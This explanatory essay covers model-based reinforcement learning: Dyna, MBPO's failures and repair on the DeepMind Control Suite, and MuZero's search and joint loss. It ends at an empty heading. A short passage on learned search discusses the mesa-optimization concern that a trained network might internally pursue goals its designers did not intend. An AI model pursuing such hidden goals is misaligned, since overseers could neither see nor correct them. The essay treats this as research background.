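# Joining a learned world model, a value function and a planner: what engineered systems show about learned search

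## World models, value functions and planners, and why their joining matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. Many programs use a model-free approach, learning a direct mapping from situations to actions without ever predicting what happens next. Others use a model-based approach, learning to predict the consequences of actions and trying actions out on those predictions, either to train themselves or to choose the next move. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the model-based approach into learning how the environment behaves and then fitting planning into the cycle of learning and acting.

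A typical model-based system has a world model that predicts the results of actions, a value function that estimates future reward, and a planner that uses both to compare courses of action. These parts depend heavily on each other. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out that better learning usually improves planning, and vice versa.

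### A corridor with a reward at the end

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Its state is the square it stands on. It has two actions, left and right, and each moves it one square, except that going left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Entering square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0.

More generally, a state is all the information about the present that is relevant to what can happen next. In the corridor, the square number is enough because it makes no difference how the robot got to square 3. If the battery could run flat on the way, the state would also have to include the charge level.

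The task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives on the k-th move is multiplied by γ^(k − 1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the reward counts in full from square 4, because it arrives on the next move. From square 1 it arrives on the fourth move at the earliest, so it counts for at most 0.9³ = 0.729 of its value. Without discounting, a robot that wandered for an hour before reaching the exit would do as well as one that walked straight there.

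A policy is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin on every square". A value function gives the total discounted reward to expect from each state onwards, and the answer depends on which policy the robot follows:

| Policy | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
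| Coin toss | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Neighbouring entries in each row constrain one another. The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. This is the Bellman equation, and in symbols it reads

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to next state s′ and reward r. Under "always right" nothing is random, so the sums drop out and v(3) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the coin toss, square 3 leads to squares 2 and 4 with equal chance, so v(3) is 0.9 times the average of their values, 0.34 and 0.71, which gives the 0.47 in the table. For the best possible policy, the equation takes the maximum over actions instead of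 the average.

The equation can also be used to learn values without working them out in advance. The table starts with all zeros, and the robot repeatedly walks right from square 1. After each move, it replaces the entry for the square it left with the reward it received plus 0.9 times the entry for the square it reached. (Practical systems move the entry only part of the way toward this new value.) On the first walk, only square 4 changes, from 0 to 1. The second walk sets square 3 to 0.9, the third sets square 2 to 0.81, and the fourth sets square 1 to 0.729. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target for one estimate contains another estimate.

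The alternative to bootstrapping is to wait for the end of the run and average the actual returns. In this example that would be quicker, because one walk would fill in the whole table. Bootstrapping allows learning before a run finishes, but it also spreads errors. Suppose a glitch sets the entry for square 4 to 2. The next walk gives square 3 a value of 1.8 before it corrects square 4, the walk after that gives square 2 a value of 1.62, and the error is gone from the table only on the fourth walk.

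A world model is a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, often with the reward. For the corridor, it could be a table of eight entries, one of which predicts that moving right from square 3 leads to square 4 with reward 0. On a slippery floor, where "right" works four times in five, the model might give the probabilities of both outcomes or just draw one at random. Feeding its predictions back in produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of states and rewards generated by the model instead of the environment. For example, the model can predict that four moves right from square 1 lead to squares 2, 3, 4 and 5 with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, without the robot moving.

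Errors build up here too. If each prediction independently has a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step rollout is right throughout only about 60% of the time. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Hamrick and colleagues observe that long rollouts hurt performance in some studies because model errors compound, while in others performance keeps improving as the search gets deeper.

### The planning loop

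If the robot is on square 3 and has a correct world model and the "always right" value table, it can choose its next move in four steps.

1. Propose some candidate actions: left and right.
2. Predict the outcome of each: square 2 with reward 0, and square 4 with reward 0.
3. Score the outcomes: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for left, and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for right.
4. Select: go right.

A serious planner repeats this loop many times and looks many moves ahead before it acts. The steps stay the same, and removing any one of them causes a particular failure.

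A planner needs proposed actions to compare. It can easily list every option when there are two actions and it looks one move ahead. Looking ten moves ahead in the corridor already gives 1,024 sequences, and a game like Go has far too many to list. Large planners therefore often use a policy prior, a learned policy that indicates which actions to try first.

Without a world model, the robot can't choose an action from the value table alone. The table ranks square 4 above square 2, but it doesn't connect the action "right" with square 4. One solution is to learn a value for each pair of state and action, so that "right on square 3" has its own entry of 0.9. This works well and is the basis of much model-free learning, but it replaces the loop with a lookup, so the robot acts without predicting the consequences.

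The scoring step needs an evaluator, which may be a value function, a model of the reward or a measure of distance to a goal. If the robot had no value table and looked two moves ahead from square 1, counting only predicted rewards, all four sequences would score zero and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. It would have to look four moves ahead to find the reward. A value function substitutes for the search beyond the point where the planner stops, so it is especially useful in tasks that cannot be searched to the end.

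The selection mechanism uses scores to choose what to do or what to examine next. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures and runs more simulations on the promising branches, uses the scores for both. Without selection, the system's scored forecasts would not affect its behaviour.

### Planning before acting, and planning during training

In decision-time planning, the system runs the loop to choose its next action. In background planning, it uses its world model during training to improve a policy or value function, which then acts without searching. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the agent uses the model to improve its behaviour while it interacts with the environment, or to improve itself while it does not.

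A background planner in the corridor would take imagined moves from the model and apply the bootstrapping update to them as if the robot had made them. This is the idea behind Dyna, an early architecture of this kind. When the robot has to act, its table is ready, so choosing a move takes almost no computation. A decision-time planner does its computation when the robot has to act and commonly discards the results after each move.

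Planning and acting from a value table can lead to different choices when the world changes. Suppose someone moves the reward from square 5 to square 1, and the robot, now on square 3, has an updated world model but an old value table. If it acts from the table alone, it keeps heading right until further training corrects the entries. A planner that looks two moves ahead gives "left, left" a score of 0.9, the highest of the four sequences, and turns round. Planning only one move ahead fails because the reward is two moves away, so the planner has to rely on the old entries for squares 2 and 4. Decision-time planning therefore adapts quickly only if the model is accurate and either the search reaches the change or the evaluator reflects it.

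Hamrick and colleagues describe a similar trade-off across published systems. Decision-time methods often cope well with uncertainty and adapt fast, but can fall short when rewards are sparse or the task requires long-term reasoning. Background methods often need less data from the environment than model-free methods but, like them, are brittle in unfamiliar situations. Decision-time planners are also slower to act, because they must finish their computation before every move. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two styles for tasks that demand fast responses. Its findings suggest that background planning does better when both styles are in their classical forms, but that modern decision-time planners can match or beat it, both when an agent learns while planning and when it transfers to a new task.

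Many systems use search both to choose actions and to train a policy. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari video games, searches before each move and then trains its policy to imitate the result. That policy guides later searches.

### Training the parts together or apart

Engineers also have to decide how to train the parts. In separate training, the parts learn at different times or on different losses (a loss is the measure of error that training reduces), with one part frozen while another learns. For the corridor, an engineer might record the robot wandering, fit a world model to the recording, freeze it, and then fit a value function. This lets the engineer inspect or replace each part separately.

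The weak point is where the three parts meet. Suppose the world model is a neural network that outputs position as a number, and it predicts 4.3 for moving right from square 3. The value function was trained on squares 1 to 4, so the value it gives position 4.3 was not fixed by training and could be too high or too low. If it is too high, the planner will head for that position, because picking the best score also tends to pick the largest overestimate.

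In joint training, a single shared loss updates the weights of all the parts. The value function then learns on the world model's own predicted states, including their quirks. MuZero's loss, for example, adds up the errors in predicted reward, value and policy, and its world model is not trained to predict future observations. A world model trained this way only needs to keep information that helps with those three predictions, which may make it poorly suited to other uses. When such a system fails, it is also harder to tell which part caused the failure. A middle option is to train the parts during the same run but give each its own loss.

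### Learned search

In the planners described so far, programmers wrote the planning loop and training produced the functions it calls. In learned search, training also produces the loop, and the network's own weights carry it out. The network need not have a separate module for each step, and the same weights may contribute to both predicting and scoring.

This makes learned search hard to recognise. A network trained only on the five-square corridor can get a perfect result by outputting "right" every time. A network that runs all four steps internally gets the same result, so performance alone can't distinguish the two. Moving the reward to the other end might, although a network could also have memorised a rule for that case. The definition of learned search therefore has to concern what happens inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning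 in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They deliberately drop the usual requirement for an explicit world model and accept any method of predicting consequences.

Some researchers worry that a network that learns to search might search for something other than what its designers intended. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out this concern at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They ask whether gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps that reduce the loss, could build a planning loop inside a network that nobody designed to plan.

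Engineered planners are the nearest precedent for learned search. Their designers joined a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism, and recorded which losses and training schedules this required and what went wrong. They also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure what it contributes. The precedent is imperfect because in most of these systems gradient descent did not have to discover the loop that joins these parts.

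People draw opposite conclusions about what gradient descent can do on its own. One view is that a planning loop helps only once much of it is in place, so a process that advances by small improvements may never reach it. Hubinger and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, defends the other view, that search-like abilities build up gradually from ordinary heuristics, with no threshold to cross.

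## Dyna: training a value function on a model's predictions

The simplest way to join a world model to a value function is to use the model to generate extra training examples. Richard Sutton did this in Dyna, an architecture he described in two papers in 1990 and another in 1991. A Dyna system learns from each real move and, between real moves, from moves that its world model predicts. It acts from its policy or value table without searching, so all its planning is background planning.

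### The Dyna loop

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, reported that a simple Dyna system could learn by trial and error, learn a world model and plan routes with it, all at the same time. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the loop in detail. The system has a policy, a value function and a world model, each with its own learning process. A switch sends the policy's actions either to the real environment or to the world model. Both return a next state and a reward, which the system uses to update its value function and policy by the same rules. The system updates the world model only after real moves.

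Sutton calls learning from predicted moves "relaxation planning". Each prediction covers only one step, but the value function stores the result of each update, and later updates can use it. Many one-step updates can therefore produce the same answer as a deep search.

In Dyna-Q, one table replaces the separate policy and value function. Its entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The update rule comes from Q-learning, a model-free method:

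$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket holds the gap between the old entry and a new target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap to close. CMPUT 397's *Worksheet 9* (2019), a handout for a course on reinforcement learning, includes a standard form of the algorithm. It repeats six steps:

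1. Observe the current state s.
2. Choose an action a, usually the one with the highest Q(s, a) and occasionally a random one.
3. Take the action and observe the reward r and next state s′.
4. Apply the update rule to this real move.
5. Store r and s′ in the model under (s, a).
6. Repeat n times: pick a random state already visited and a random action already taken there, look up the stored result, and apply the update rule to it.

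Without steps 5 and 6, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. The model is a table of what happened the last time the agent took each action in each state, which is enough as long as the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor starts on square 2, so the reward of 1 is three moves away. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 1 and every entry starts at zero. The robot walks right to square 5. Its first two moves change no entries, because they earn no reward and lead to squares whose entries are still zero. The third earns 1, so the values of moving right from squares 2, 3 and 4 are now 0, 0 and 1. Plain Q-learning needs two more walks to correct the values for squares 2 and 3.

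Dyna-Q already has the three moves in its model. Replaying the move from square 3 sets its entry to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and then replaying the move from square 2 sets its entry to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The values are now 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are correct, and the robot has not moved again. The order matters, because replaying square 2 before square 3 leaves square 2's entry at zero. Dyna-Q picks its replays at random, so it needs six on average to correct both entries, and ten are enough about 90% of the time.

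Those replays added no information, because the first walk contained everything needed to fill in the table. One-step Q-learning had used only part of that information. Dyna helps more in a maze, where walks cross and the model can join the start of one to the end of another.

### How much experience the model saves

Sutton tested the idea on a 6-by-9 grid with barriers, where only reaching the goal earned a reward. He compared systems that made 0, 10 or 100 predicted moves for every real one and averaged the results over 100 runs. The system with 100 predicted moves had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the system with none had learned only the last step before the goal, while the one with 100 was building a policy that would reach almost back to the start by the end of that trip. In a similar test in the course worksheet, on a maze with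 47 open squares, Dyna-Q took about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance without planning, five with five replays per move and three with fifty.

The savings in experience have a price in computation. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, measured both on a much larger grid of 3,277 states:

| Needed to converge | Q-learning | Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
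|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 531,000 | 62,000 | 28,000 |
| Updates | 531,000 | 3,055,000 | 1,010,000 |

Dyna needed less than an eighth of the experience but nearly six times as many updates. It made about 2.5 million extra updates to save 469,000 real steps, so on this task it saves time if a real step takes longer than about five and a half updates. A physical robot's steps take far longer than that, but with a simulator that runs as fast as the learning code, Dyna might waste time.

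Prioritized sweeping is a variant that responds to a change in a state's value by next updating the states that lead there, instead of choosing replays at random. In the corridor, it would go from square 4 to square 3 and then to square 2. On the large grid, it needed half as much experience as Dyna and a third as many updates, with the same kind of model. The choice of which predictions to train on can therefore matter a lot, even when all of them are right.

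### When the model is wrong

In all these tests the model contained only correct information. Sutton also tried mazes that changed partway through a run, using ten predicted moves per real move. In the first, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened elsewhere. The system with a separate policy and value function earned almost no further reward, while the Dyna-Q systems reliably found the new path after about 800 steps.

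In the other maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old route stayed open. Plain Dyna-Q never took the shortcut because its model still had a barrier there, and following the old route never exposed the error. Extra planning makes this worse, because each replay strengthens the preference for the old route.

When a path closes, the model is too optimistic, and the robot discovers the error by running into the barrier. A new shortcut makes the model too pessimistic, so the robot avoids the place where it would discover the shortcut, and the error can last indefinitely. The deep version of Dyna described below has a similar pessimism.

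Sutton's remedy was Dyna-Q+, which adds a bonus to each action's reward that grows with the square root of the number of steps since the last real attempt. Planning spreads these bonuses back through the table, so the robot will make long detours to check an old assumption. Of the three systems, only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, it earned slightly less reward than it could have because it kept checking poor actions. Sutton noted that in a world that never changes, it would eventually do worse than plain Dyna-Q.

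### MBPO: Dyna with neural networks

A table works for a small maze, but not for a simulated robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. In 2019 Janner and colleagues adapted Dyna to this setting with Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which uses neural networks for the model, the values and the policy.

MBPO builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular model-free method. SAC trains a critic network, which estimates the value of an action in a state, and an actor network, the policy, which learns to choose actions with high estimates. SAC also rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied, so that it explores. SAC stores its real moves in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of them.

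*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes MBPO as adding a world model, an ensemble of several networks trained on the same task. Each network predicts the next state and the reward as a probability distribution, with a mean and a variance. The variance should be large where the network has had little data or conflicting data. To produce training examples, MBPO takes a real state from the replay buffer, picks an action with the current policy and uses the model to predict the result. It may continue from the predicted state for a few more steps. MBPO then uses SAC's update rules to train the actor and critic on a mixture of real and predicted moves.

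In Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's implementation of MBPO, an ensemble of seven networks generates 400 predicted moves for every real one. Predicted moves make up 95% of each training batch, which leaves about 13 real moves in a batch of 256. MBPO also updates its actor and critic twenty times per real move, while SAC updates them once.

The model, actor and critic all learn during the same run, but the model trains to match real transitions, while the actor and critic train on SAC's losses. The critic's errors never adjust the model, so training does nothing to make the model especially accurate where the critic depends on it. The model's task is also harder than that of the table in Dyna-Q, because the table only repeats results that really occurred, while MBPO's model has to predict the results of actions the robot never tried in that state. These predictions can teach the critic something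 new, but they can also be wrong.

### Why the rollouts are short

Errors build up over an imagined rollout at a rate that depends on the system. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.01 at every step, and the motion magnifies existing error by 20% per step, as might happen with a pole balanced on its end. The error is 0.01 after one step and 0.26 after ten. If the motion instead halves existing error at each step, as it might for a heavily damped joint, the error never exceeds 0.02.

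In real models, the error added at each step also tends to grow as the imagined state drifts away from anything the robot has experienced, because the model has to make predictions about situations it never trained on.

Janner and colleagues limited this by keeping rollouts short and starting each one from a real state. The starting point is then exactly right, and errors have only a few steps to build up. The system can still account for what happens after a rollout ends because, as Sutton explained, the value function carries the consequences of each step back to the steps before it. In the corridor, one-step replays were enough to carry the reward from square 5 back to square 2.

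Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used rollouts of a single step, the shortest possible. On six simulated-robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test environments, their one-step MBPO consistently learned faster than SAC and finished with higher scores. It also needed no more real experience than the original MBPO, so the original's longer rollouts had no visible advantage on these tasks.

### Failures in the DeepMind Control Suite

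The DeepMind Control Suite is another standard collection of simulated-robot tasks. It uses the same physics engine as the Gym tasks above and many similar robots, but the physical parameters, rewards and rules for ending a run differ. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on fifteen of its tasks with the settings that had worked in Gym. On six tasks, MBPO never improved on the random policy it started with, while SAC made progress on all six. (Their follow-up paper reports seven failures.) On the rest, MBPO was slower than SAC or about as fast.

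MBPO without its synthetic data is SAC, so the synthetic data must be responsible for its failure. To check whether the problem was specific to MBPO, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested Aligned Latent Models, a Dyna-style method that adds a world model to a different model-free algorithm. It also failed on the six tasks and did well once they removed the synthetic data. They don't claim that the Dyna idea is unsound, and they point out that DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a world model, is highly sample-efficient on the same suite.

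MBPO had been in wide use for about five years by then and had around a thousand citations, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had run it on the DeepMind tasks. They attribute this partly to the computing time the experiments require. They estimate that one figure in their paper, which took about four GPU-days with their code, would have taken over 100 with the original code.

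They then went through the likely explanations:

- **Model error.** On the Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of what it was predicting. On the failing tasks it settled above 25%, and on the hopper tasks (a one-legged robot) above 100%. Changing the model's size, learning rate and training schedule reduced the error but did not improve the policy.
- **Too much synthetic data.** On a task called humanoid-stand, even a small share of synthetic data badly damaged performance.
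- **Networks that had stopped learning.** Long training can leave a network less able to learn new things. Resetting the world model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the actor and critic helped on three of the six tasks, but SAC gained from the same resets and stayed ahead of MBPO on most tasks.

The most informative test replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every synthetic move was correct. MBPO could then improve on tasks where it had failed completely. But on four of the six tasks in this test, which included some where ordinary MBPO had shown promise, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Model error therefore explains the complete failures much better than it explains why MBPO lost its advantage over SAC.

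Another clue is that the critic's estimates on the failing tasks either fell to implausible lows, around minus 100 million, or settled near zero. Underestimates like these are hard to unlearn because a policy avoids actions with low estimates, so it rarely collects the experience that would correct them. Dyna-Q missed the shortcut for the same reason. Adding layer normalisation, a technique that limits extreme outputs, to the critic made the lows less extreme, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.

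Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first described the gap as fundamental and said modern techniques could not close it, but a few months later they closed much of it.

### Two faults in the model's training targets

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) studied how the world model learns. A failing policy collects poor data, which could itself spoil the model, so they tested what the model learned from good data. They trained SAC agents on Walker2d, a Gym task where MBPO works, and on humanoid-stand, where it fails. They then fed the transitions from each task's best SAC agent to MBPO's model a little at a time, as if the agent were collecting them.

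On humanoid-stand, the model's reward predictions clustered near zero, even though the real rewards in the data were well above that. The cause was a difference in scale. MBPO's model predicts the change in state and the reward together, with a single loss, so if the state values are much larger than the reward, errors in the state dominate the loss. Suppose the loss is plain squared error, and a joint speed typically varies by 10 and the reward by 0.1. Always predicting the average reward adds only 0.01 to the loss, while failing to explain the last 1% of the variance in speed adds 1, a hundred times as much. Training will therefore mostly reduce the error in speed and do little to improve the reward predictions.

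The critic then learns from these predictions. In the corridor, suppose 95% of the training examples for moving right from square 4 come from a model that always predicts a reward of 0, and the other 5% are real and have a reward of 1. A critic that fits the average learns a value of 0.05 for that move, when the true value is 1. This error carries back to the earlier squares, giving values of 0.045 for square 3 and 0.04 for square 2.

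To fix this, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil normalised the model's targets, rescaling the reward and each component of the state using the mean and spread in the replay buffer so that all of them counted about equally in the loss. MBPO already normalised the model's inputs but not its targets. With the change, the reward predictions on humanoid-stand became accurate, the critic's estimates rose as the robot explored, and MBPO beat a random policy on that task for the first time, though it still did worse than SAC.

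The remaining fault was in how the model represented the next state. MBPO predicts the residual, which is the change from the current state ("the joint turns by 0.1" rather than "the joint will be at 3.1"). This is common in model-based reinforcement learning because most quantities change little from one moment to the next, so the current state is already close to the answer. But on humanoid-stand the model's predicted variance was much higher than on Walker2d, even with normalised targets. The simulator is deterministic, so the variance reflected how poorly the model had learned the motion. When the model predicted the next state directly, its variance dropped sharply and the policy improved further.

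Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested every combination of the two changes on all seven failing tasks:

| What the model predicts | Targets on their original scales | Normalised targets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state (original MBPO) | Near random | Modest gains, but returns stay low |
| Next state directly | Close to random | Strong, stable returns on five of seven tasks |

Neither change alone restored performance. This matters for whether a learner that improves in small steps could find such a combination. Together, the two changes beat SAC on five tasks, three with a humanoid robot and two with a four-legged one. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the repaired system Fixing That Free Lunch. It also matched the original MBPO on all six Gym tasks, so the gains on one benchmark did not come at the expense of the other.

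The result is also evidence against a popular way of handling bad models, which is to use only the predictions with low estimated uncertainty. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two descendants of MBPO that do this on humanoid-stand. M2AC keeps the half of the predicted moves on which the ensemble agrees best and lowers their rewards in proportion to the remaining disagreement. MACURA can reject every prediction if the uncertainty is too high. Both did no better than a random policy until the two changes were made to their world models. A filter based on disagreement will probably miss a mistake that all the networks share, and lowering rewards cannot help when the rewards are already too low. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used only one task and did not tune either method extensively.

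The evidence for the diagnosis comes mostly from one task, humanoid-stand, and some of the key curves come from a single training run, although the paper reports the same underestimated rewards in several runs. The final comparison with SAC is better supported, with six runs per task. The paper does not return to the earlier test with a perfect model, so it leaves unexplained why a repaired but imperfect model beat SAC on five tasks when a perfect one failed to beat it consistently on four of six. The two tests used different sets of tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

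The two tasks that the repair did not fix both use the hopper. Its observations include a contact sensor, whose reading jumps when the foot hits the ground. The model predicts each quantity as a single bell curve, which fits poorly when a value is either near zero or large. With the sensor removed, the repaired system matched SAC at making the hopper stand but still did worse than SAC at making it hop.

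## MuZero: one network trained through a tree search

MBPO struggled partly because it used a single loss, in which errors in predicting joint angles and speeds outweighed errors in predicting the reward. MuZero (2019) avoids this conflict because its world model doesn't have to predict what the environment will look like. MuZero trains the model, value function and policy together on the results of its tree search.

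### What AlphaZero had and MuZero lacks

MuZero's search comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero's single neural network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose each move, and the network then learns to imitate the search's choices and predict who won.

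Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero is not given the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) lists three ways AlphaZero's search used the rules: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves at every point in the tree, and to recognise the end of a game. In MuZero, a learned model does all of this except at the root of the tree, which is the real current position, where MuZero can still look up the legal moves.

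Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of an imagined game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

### Three learned functions

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

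- **Representation, h.** This turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers written s⁰.
- **Dynamics, g.** This takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (r¹, s¹) = g(s⁰, a¹). Applying it repeatedly produces an imagined rollout.
- **Prediction, f.** This takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: (p, v) = f(s).

Together h and g form the world model, while f supplies the policy prior and the value function.

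For Atari video games, h takes the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, and compresses about 885,000 colour values into 9,216 numbers. For chess it takes the last 100 positions, because some draws depend on the history of the game. Training does not push the hidden state to resemble a board or a screen, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct one. The original g is deterministic, so the same state and action always give the same prediction. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games of chance for later work.

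### The search

Each round of the search, called a simulation, has three stages.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it picks an action it has not yet tried from that state.
2. **Expansion.** The function g predicts the reward and hidden state for the new action, f gives that state a policy and a value, and the search adds the state to the tree.
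3. **Backup.** The search goes back up the path. It combines the predicted rewards with the discounted value of the new state and averages the result into its running estimate for each action on the way.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The score that guides selection is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average value found so far for action a, P(a) is the prior probability the policy gives it, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior probability that the search has rarely tried. The coefficient c starts at 1.25 and grows to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

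### Thirteen simulations by hand

Suppose the search looks only one move ahead and chooses between two actions, A and B. The policy gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but the value function returns 0.1 on every visit to A and 0.6 on every visit to B. The constant c stays at 1.25, untried actions have Q = 0, and ties go to the action with the higher prior.

| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
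|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie) |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | A |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | A |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 | A |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A (tie) |
| 6 | 5, 0 | 0.47 | 0.56 | B |
| 7 | 5, 1 | 0.51 | 0.91 | B |
| 8 | 5, 2 | 0.54 | 0.82 | B |
| 9 | 5, 3 | 0.57 | 0.78 | B |
| 10 | 5, 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| 11 | 5, 5 | 0.63 | 0.73 | B |
| 12 | 5, 6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | B |
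| 13 | 5, 7 | 0.68 | 0.71 | B |

In simulation 2, for example, A scores 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6. The first five simulations go to A because it has the higher prior. Meanwhile A's bonus shrinks and B's grows, so the sixth goes to B and returns a much better value. B then gets every remaining visit.

The search ends with 5 visits to A and 8 to B, or 38% and 62%, which reverses the order of the two moves in the prior (80% and 20%). These visit shares become the policy's training target. When MuZero next searches this position, its prior will lean less towards A and the search will reach B sooner. This improves the policy only if the values are right. If B's 0.6 were an overestimate, the same process would train the policy towards a bad move.

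MuZero also uses the visit counts to choose its actual move. Early in Atari training, it picks each action in proportion to its visits, so B has a 62% chance. In the last quarter of training, it first raises the counts to the fourth power, which increases B's chance to 87%.

The example leaves out the slow growth of c, which would move one of A's visits to a later simulation but give the same final count. It also leaves out how MuZero rescales Q values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Without this step, Atari values, which can run into the thousands, would make the bonus irrelevant. Here, rescaling would turn 0.1 and 0.6 into 0 and 1 and favour B even more. In a real search, the values also change as the tree grows.

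### The loss

To train, MuZero picks a moment from a stored game and encodes it with h. It then applies g five times in a row, feeding in the five actions that it really took next. At each step it compares its predictions with what the game and the searches produced. The loss is

$$L_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl( E_k^{\text{reward}} + E_k^{\text{value}} + E_k^{\text{policy}} \bigr) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad K = 5$$

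The subscript t marks the real moment where the sequence starts, and k counts the steps the model has taken since. The last term penalises large weights (θ stands for all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty). Each E measures how far a prediction is from its target, and there are three kinds of target:

- The reward target is the reward the game gave. Go, chess and shogi have no rewards before the end, so MuZero drops this term for them.
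- The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the discounted value that a search found ten steps later. This is bootstrapping, and with a discount of 0.997 the later value still counts for 97%.
- The policy target is the search's visit shares, such as the 38% and 62% above.

For the example position, the policy loss starts at about 1.08 and reaches its minimum of about 0.67 when the predicted policy equals the visit shares.

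One loss therefore trains all three functions. An error in the fifth predicted value sends gradients through f, all five uses of g, and h. No gradient passes through the search. The visit shares enter the loss as fixed numbers, so training does not calculate how a slightly different value for B would have changed the counts of 5 and 8. The search affects the network only by supplying targets and choosing which moves go into the stored games.

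### What engineers wrote and what training produced

The division of labour is easiest to see along the planning loop.

| Step | Produced by training | Written by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Policy prior | The weight the search gives to the prior, and the removal of illegal moves at the root |
| Predict | Representation and dynamics functions | The rule that each simulation adds one new state |
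| Score | Predicted rewards and values | Discounting, averaging and rescaling |
| Select | Nothing | The score formula, its constants and the number of simulations |

The selection mechanism uses learned numbers but has no weights of its own. Engineers also designed the training targets, the five-step unrolling and the replay buffer, which keeps the last million games for a board game or the last 125,000 sequences of 200 moves for an Atari game. For Atari, MuZero samples more often from moments where the value estimated by the search differed most from the observed return.

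Joint training also required controlling the scale of gradients and hidden states. The five uses of g share weights and each feeds the next, so gradients from later steps add up at the earlier ones. If every step sent back a gradient of size 1, the first use of g would receive a total of 5. Schrittwieser and colleagues halve the gradient each time it passes back through g, which reduces that total to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.9, and keeps it below 2 for any sequence length. They also divide each step's loss by five and rescale the hidden state to lie between 0 and 1.

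So gradient descent made the three functions fit one another, but it did not have to discover that searching with them would help.

### Value equivalence

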